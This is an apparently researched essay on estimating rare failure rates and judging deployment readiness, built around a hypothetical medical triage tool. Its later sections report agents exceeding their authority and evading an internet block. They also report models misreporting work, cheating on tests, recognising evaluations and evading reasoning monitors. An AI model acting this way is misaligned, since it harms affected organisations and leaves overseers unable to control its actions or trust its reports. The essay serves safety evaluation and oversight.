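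Much lower estimates are unconfirmed, because 10,000 attempts would probably contain no harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was five in a trillion. An innocent rewording raised it to 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was zero, but a rewording raised it to 14%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

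Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. From 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they could reliably forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, extrapolating by a factor of only 2.3. Their method requires access to the model's internals, and it does not count any harm that the AI model judging the answers fails to detect.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The original model writes many answers at once. At intervals they pause it, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and drop some of the others. Suppose five of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous. They might generate 50 continuations from those five and 50 from the other 95. Each continuation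 of a dangerous-looking answer then counts for 0.001 of the total and each of the others for 0.019, so the two groups keep their original shares of 5% and 95%.

They prove that the estimate is unbiased however they group the answers. But a poor grouping wastes effort and can still cause a single run to miss a rare kind of harm. The same samples remain usable if the assessor later changes the definition of harm, whereas an unsafe model built around the old definition may rarely produce harm that fits the new one.

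### An estimate is not an upper bound

To approve a system, an assessor needs an upper bound that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. The rule of three provides one without assuming anything about where the failures are, while importance sampling relies on such an assumption to save effort.

In the original triage example, the tester saw five errors among the 500 patients with head injuries and none among the other 500, and estimated an error rate of one in 100,000. But by the rule of three, finding no errors in 500 patients without head injuries establishes only that the rate among such patients is below 0.6%. They make up nearly the whole population, so the upper bound for the tool is also about 0.6%, or 600 times the estimate. A random sample of 1,000 patients without an error would have given a bound of 0.3%. An assessor who isn't willing to assume where the errors are therefore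 gets a weaker bound by concentrating the tests on one group.

The estimate is more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. It is unbiased and can't be negative, so it can reach 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, its average would exceed the true rate. The true rate is therefore above one twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence. If the estimate for the triage tool were one error in 1,000, the service could conclude that the tool errs more than once in 20,000 uses and misses its target of one in 100,000. A low estimate can't show with the same confidence that the tool meets its target, because the test may have missed a whole class of errors.

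An assessor can place more trust in a low estimate if random sampling has confirmed the method at similar rates, in similar systems. So far, the lowest rates have been confirmed only in very small models:

| Study | System | Range checked against random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Small collision-prediction network | Down to about one in three million |
| Uesato and colleagues | Simulated car and human body | About one in 1,000 and one in 110,000 |
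| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Language models with one to four layers | One in 100,000 to one in a billion |
| Jones and colleagues | Commercial language models | Up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test |
| Angell and colleagues | Openly available language models | Down to about one in 10,000 |

For language models in actual use, the lowest confirmed failure rate for whole answers is about ten times the triage tool's limit. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, "not certified bounds", and recommend combining them with tests on real inputs. The triage service could use a guided search to find errors quickly while it develops the tool, then run a random test on the finished version to get an upper bound on its failure rate.

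### What formal verification can prove

A mathematical proof of the kind Christiano proposed, known as *formal verification*, can give a stronger guarantee than any test. Within the range of inputs the proof covers, the upper bound on the failure rate is zero, however rare or malicious the input. For the collision network, researchers could prove or disprove all 500 statements this way. Another standard example is a network that computes how an unmanned aircraft should steer to avoid a second aircraft. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, and engineers have written ten rules whose violation would mean a collision.

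These proofs become much harder as networks grow. Many networks are built from units that are either on or off for a given input, and a verifier may have to consider every combination. The collision network has 19 such units in one layer, which gives about 524,000 combinations, but 300 units would give about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method can verify every large network in a manageable time. In 2018, Webb and colleagues reported that exact proofs didn't extend to ordinary image classifiers.

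A verifier can save work by proving something slightly stronger than necessary. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method calculates a region that contains every output the network could give when someone changes an image slightly. If the whole region is safe, the network is safe for that image. If part of the region is unsafe, the network may still be safe for that image, because the region also contains outputs the network would never give. The method therefore gives a minimum for the share of images that are safe, while Webb and colleagues' sampling gives an estimated maximum. When Webb and colleagues tested Wong and Kolter's method on a small network for reading handwritten digits, it ran out of memory when they allowed larger changes.

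A large language model has billions of parameters, and even with a much faster verifier, a developer would still face Christiano's other obstacle, the need to define bad behaviour precisely. For a small triage network that takes numerical measurements, a developer could try to prove that a lower blood oxygen level never reduces a patient's priority. But when patients describe their symptoms in their own words, there is no formula for identifying those who need urgent care. Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could formally define bad behaviour as whatever a second language model labels as bad. A proof would then have to cover both models, and it would not rule out harmful answers that the second model failed to recognise.

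## Judging whether a system is reliable enough to deploy

Test results alone rarely settle whether to deploy a system. Most published evaluations of AI agents are only precise enough to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 90% one, whereas the triage tool is allowed only one error in 100,000 uses. The decision therefore also depends on how much damage the system could do before someone stops it, and on what people lose by going without it.

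### What evaluations of agents can rule out

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that reliability had improved much less than capability. They used 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks and 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

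| Dimension | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Low for all models, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | Most models coped with faults, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Better on average, but not always useful for spotting which tasks went wrong |
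| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | Fewer violations in recent models, most often wrong charges or refunds |

The consistency score for a task's results is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The finding on predictability matters to anyone who wants a person to handle doubtful cases. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to identify the tasks it will fail.

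Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the browsing tasks. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint, which any decline in safety violates. An agent that became more consistent but began to refund the wrong customers would violate it, whatever its overall score.

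These tests are far too small to show that a system meets a demanding reliability target. An agent that completed all 26 customer-service tasks five times would have 130 successes, but by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, assuming the attempts are independent. If an agent that succeeds at a task once always succeeds at it, there are effectively only 26 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. They also warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that a good score shouldn't be sufficient for release.

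### Task lengths at 50%, 80% and 99%

The success rate that an evaluator chooses can greatly change how capable a model appears. A well-known example is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) stresses that this measures how much human work a model can replace at that success rate, not how long the model can work alone.

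On the older version of METR's task set, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released a few months earlier, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

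METR's chart doesn't give a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Anyone can calculate one by extending the curve, but the results are too implausible to rely on. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of success on 289-minute tasks and an 80% chance on tasks 10.7 times shorter, at 27 minutes. If the curve keeps the same shape, a 99% chance requires tasks about 2,600 times shorter than 289 minutes, or seven seconds. The same calculation gives GPT-5, the less capable model, a longer horizon of 29 seconds. At one failure in 100,000, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 50 millionths of a second.

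The data can't support extending the fitted curve to 99.999% reliability. METR (2026) lists about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to over 20 hours, and estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The curve can also fit the results poorly. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. A curve that fits poorly around 50% can't reliably predict performance at 99.999%, where failures may come from faulty tools or misread instructions and have little to do with a task's length.

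Newer models are even harder to measure. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this task set. METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test to discover the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. Counting those attempts as successes makes the model look more capable, but they are serious failures for a deployment decision.

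METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can mark, but when they were asked to design evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap also appears in ordinary work. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. An assessor therefore needs results from the intended work, at a success rate close to the one required.

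### What a safety case must argue

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its use to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems, and says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

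The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a similar document, a "dependability case". Developers must state which properties they claim, at what level, and on what assumptions about the system's surroundings, and must connect each test or analysis to a claim. The council recommends that reviewing the case take at most a tenth as much work as writing it, so that outsiders can follow the argument and check it. It also advises developers to build the case alongside the system, because building one afterwards is rarely feasible.

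For the triage tool, the case would have to establish at least the following:

- The tool gives too low a priority at most once in 100,000 uses, for patients who use the languages in the tests and while enough nurses are available.
- No more than 1% of these errors are fatal, according to follow-up of real patients.
- The doctors who mark the test results detect nearly all errors.
- The model and its checking program don't share a blind spot large enough to break the limit.
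- The claim lapses if the service changes the model, admits a new group of patients or cuts the number of nurses.

It is easy to overlook differences between the setting where a system proved reliable and the one where it will be deployed. The National Research Council gives the example of guidance software that worked dependably on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where its assumptions no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

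AI developers have only begun to work this way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. "Sufficiently minimized" isn't a numerical threshold, so two reviewers with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions.

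OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. The proposal does not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

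It makes sense to require a safety case before a model has any users, because an agent in training can already act on real computers if its environment doesn't contain it. Several events in 2026 showed that this can happen.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the discovery of this breach led to a series of similar admissions, and that California later sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

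Tests revealed the same tendency. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models simulated security work and recorded how often they attacked software outside their instructions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Sometimes the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that a model might behave differently if it suspected a simulation. The rates therefore don't carry over to ordinary use, but even at a thousandth of its test rate, GPT-6 Astra would complete such an attack in about three runs in 10,000.

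GPT-5.5 carried out no such attacks, but the institute tested it on a smaller set. For example, 50 runs without an attack would still be compatible with an attack rate of 6%, roughly that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other evaluators have found even higher rates. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that models broke at least one of their task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get round boundaries about 85% less often than past models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. An assessor can't compare this with a requirement without knowing the past models' rate. An 85% reduction would turn a rate of one in 100 tasks into about one in 670, but a rate of one in ten into only about one in 67.

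### Staged release and the damage possible before a stop

A developer can learn how a system behaves in real use without exposing everyone to it at once. In a *staged release*, a small group uses the system first, and the developer checks the results before letting more people in. The harm that a fault can do at each stage is roughly

uses per day × failure rate × days until someone stops the system × harm per failure

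A developer controls the first and third of these directly, even when it doesn't know the failure rate.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use, by the company's own staff, of a model that can pursue a task for a very long time. This use exposed kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions, because each step could look acceptable on its own. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

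The same case shows that a limited release doesn't always confine the harm. The model published a result on a public website after its user had told it to share the result only within the company. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other people had already seen and used the method. Nobody was hurt, but a leak of medical records would have been just as hard to reverse. Fortune (2025) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, who objects more generally that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. Staged release can therefore limit harms that are proportional to the number of users, but it offers little protection if one copy of a system could cause a catastrophe on its first day.

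Stopping an AI system often takes longer than raising an alert about it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 for its most capable models. Monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

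OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of agents to attack its own defences, repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access before it resumed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it also built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control shortens only the delay between the order and the halt. If an alert still takes 15 minutes and staff take another 30 to decide, an agent can act for 45 minutes before anyone gives the order.

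Outsiders also need to be able to check such repairs. METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, including METR, would work inside the company with access to its models and monitoring.

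### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model misreported what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision shows that a company can act on test results before users are harmed, even under strong commercial pressure.

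Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In OpenAI's account, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

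Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well report much more accurately than the cancelled model, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6. But OpenAI gave no maximum rate for misleading reports or unauthorised actions, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or OpenAI changed the standard. GPT-6.2 also shows signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results weaker evidence than they would have been for an earlier model.

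### A staged plan for the triage tool

The triage service can avoid this ambiguity by publishing its stopping rule before it starts. Suppose it first runs the tool silently on all its patients while nurses make every decision. It then lets the tool decide for 1% of patients, then 10%, then all of them, for about five weeks each. The table shows how many errors would stop each stage, and how likely the rule is to catch a tool that errs ten times as often as the limit allows.

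| Stage | Uses | Errors expected at the limit | Stop at | Chance of stopping a tool at the limit | Chance of stopping a tool ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, 11 days | 300,000 | 3 | 1 error | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% of patients | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 error | 10% | 63% |
| 10% of patients | 100,000 | 1 | 4 errors | 2% | 99% |
| All patients | 1 million | 10 | 18 errors | 1% | Nearly 100% |

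The silent trial provides most of the statistical evidence. The live stages are meant to catch problems that it can't reveal, such as a fault that sends results to the wrong patient, or people who describe their symptoms differently when they know that no nurse will read them. Starting with a small share of patients also limits the harm. Suppose such a fault causes one error in 1,000 uses and takes a week to discover. With 1% of patients, it would cause about two errors and 0.02 deaths on average, compared with about 190 errors and two deaths with all patients.

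A count over five weeks reacts too slowly to a sudden fault at full scale, so the service needs a second trigger, such as three errors among any one day's patients. A tool exactly at the limit would set off this trigger by chance about once a year. A fault that caused 27 errors a day would set it off within hours if doctors discovered the errors that quickly.

Some observations should stop the rollout whatever the count:

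- The tool does something outside its authority, such as altering a patient's record, even if no harm follows.
- The model and its checking program both miss a case for the same reason, which the safety case had treated as very unlikely.
- The service loses its means of finding errors, for example because hospitals stop sending back patients' outcomes.

In each case, an assumption in the safety case has proved false, so the earlier results no longer support the claim. A named doctor should be able to return patients to nurses at once without asking permission, and the tool should pause automatically if nobody answers an alert. This works only if the service keeps enough nurses ready, which makes the last stage expensive.

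If the tool makes four or fewer errors in its first million live uses, the service has again confirmed the target with 95% confidence. Five to 17 errors neither confirm the target nor trigger a stop, so the service would have to continue the stage or reduce the tool's role. A new version of the model has to go back to the silent trial.

### The harm of withholding a useful system

Delaying deployment can also kill people, though the victims are harder to identify. If nurses now cause five deaths a year and the tool would cause one every ten years, each month without the tool leads to 0.4 more deaths on average. The staged plan postpones the equivalent of 80 days of full use, which leads to about one more death.

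Whether these stages are worthwhile depends on how likely a hidden fault is and how soon somebody would find it. With the fault that causes one error in 1,000 uses, the system would cause about 1.8 more deaths a week than nurses do. If the service expected to find the fault within a week, skipping every stage would save lives on average unless the chance of such a fault exceeded about 60%. If discovery took a month, the threshold would be about 14%. The delay from the silent trial alone would lead to only about 0.15 deaths, and the trial would probably catch most faults, so a service worried about delay should shorten the live stages first.

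RAND used the same reasoning to favour early release of driverless cars, and its argument has the same limit. If the hidden fault could kill 1,000 people before anyone stopped it, a one-in-1,000 chance of that happening would justify the delay. When a catastrophe threatens millions, almost any realistic delay does little harm by comparison, unless the system would itself prevent harm on that scale.

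For general-purpose models, nobody can do this calculation with much confidence. The long-running model that OpenAI paused had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, so the company gave up some scientific work while access was suspended. Jain said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, and Mint describes one between a model that persists with difficult tasks and one that reliably stays within its limits. GPT-6.2 arrived less than seven weeks after the planned October release, which suggests that cancelling one version did users fairly little harm.

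Competition complicates the argument, because if a careful company waits while a less careful one releases a similar system, users get the benefits but the risk remains. In December 2026, OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing, and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of capability. The proposal left open who would enforce this requirement.

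A developer can sometimes release a system in a limited role instead of fully. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that the required reliability rise with an agent's autonomy. The triage service could offer its tool to nurses as a second opinion while gathering evidence about the tool's reliability. This would bring some of the benefit and leave the decision with a person, provided the nurses still judged each case for themselves.
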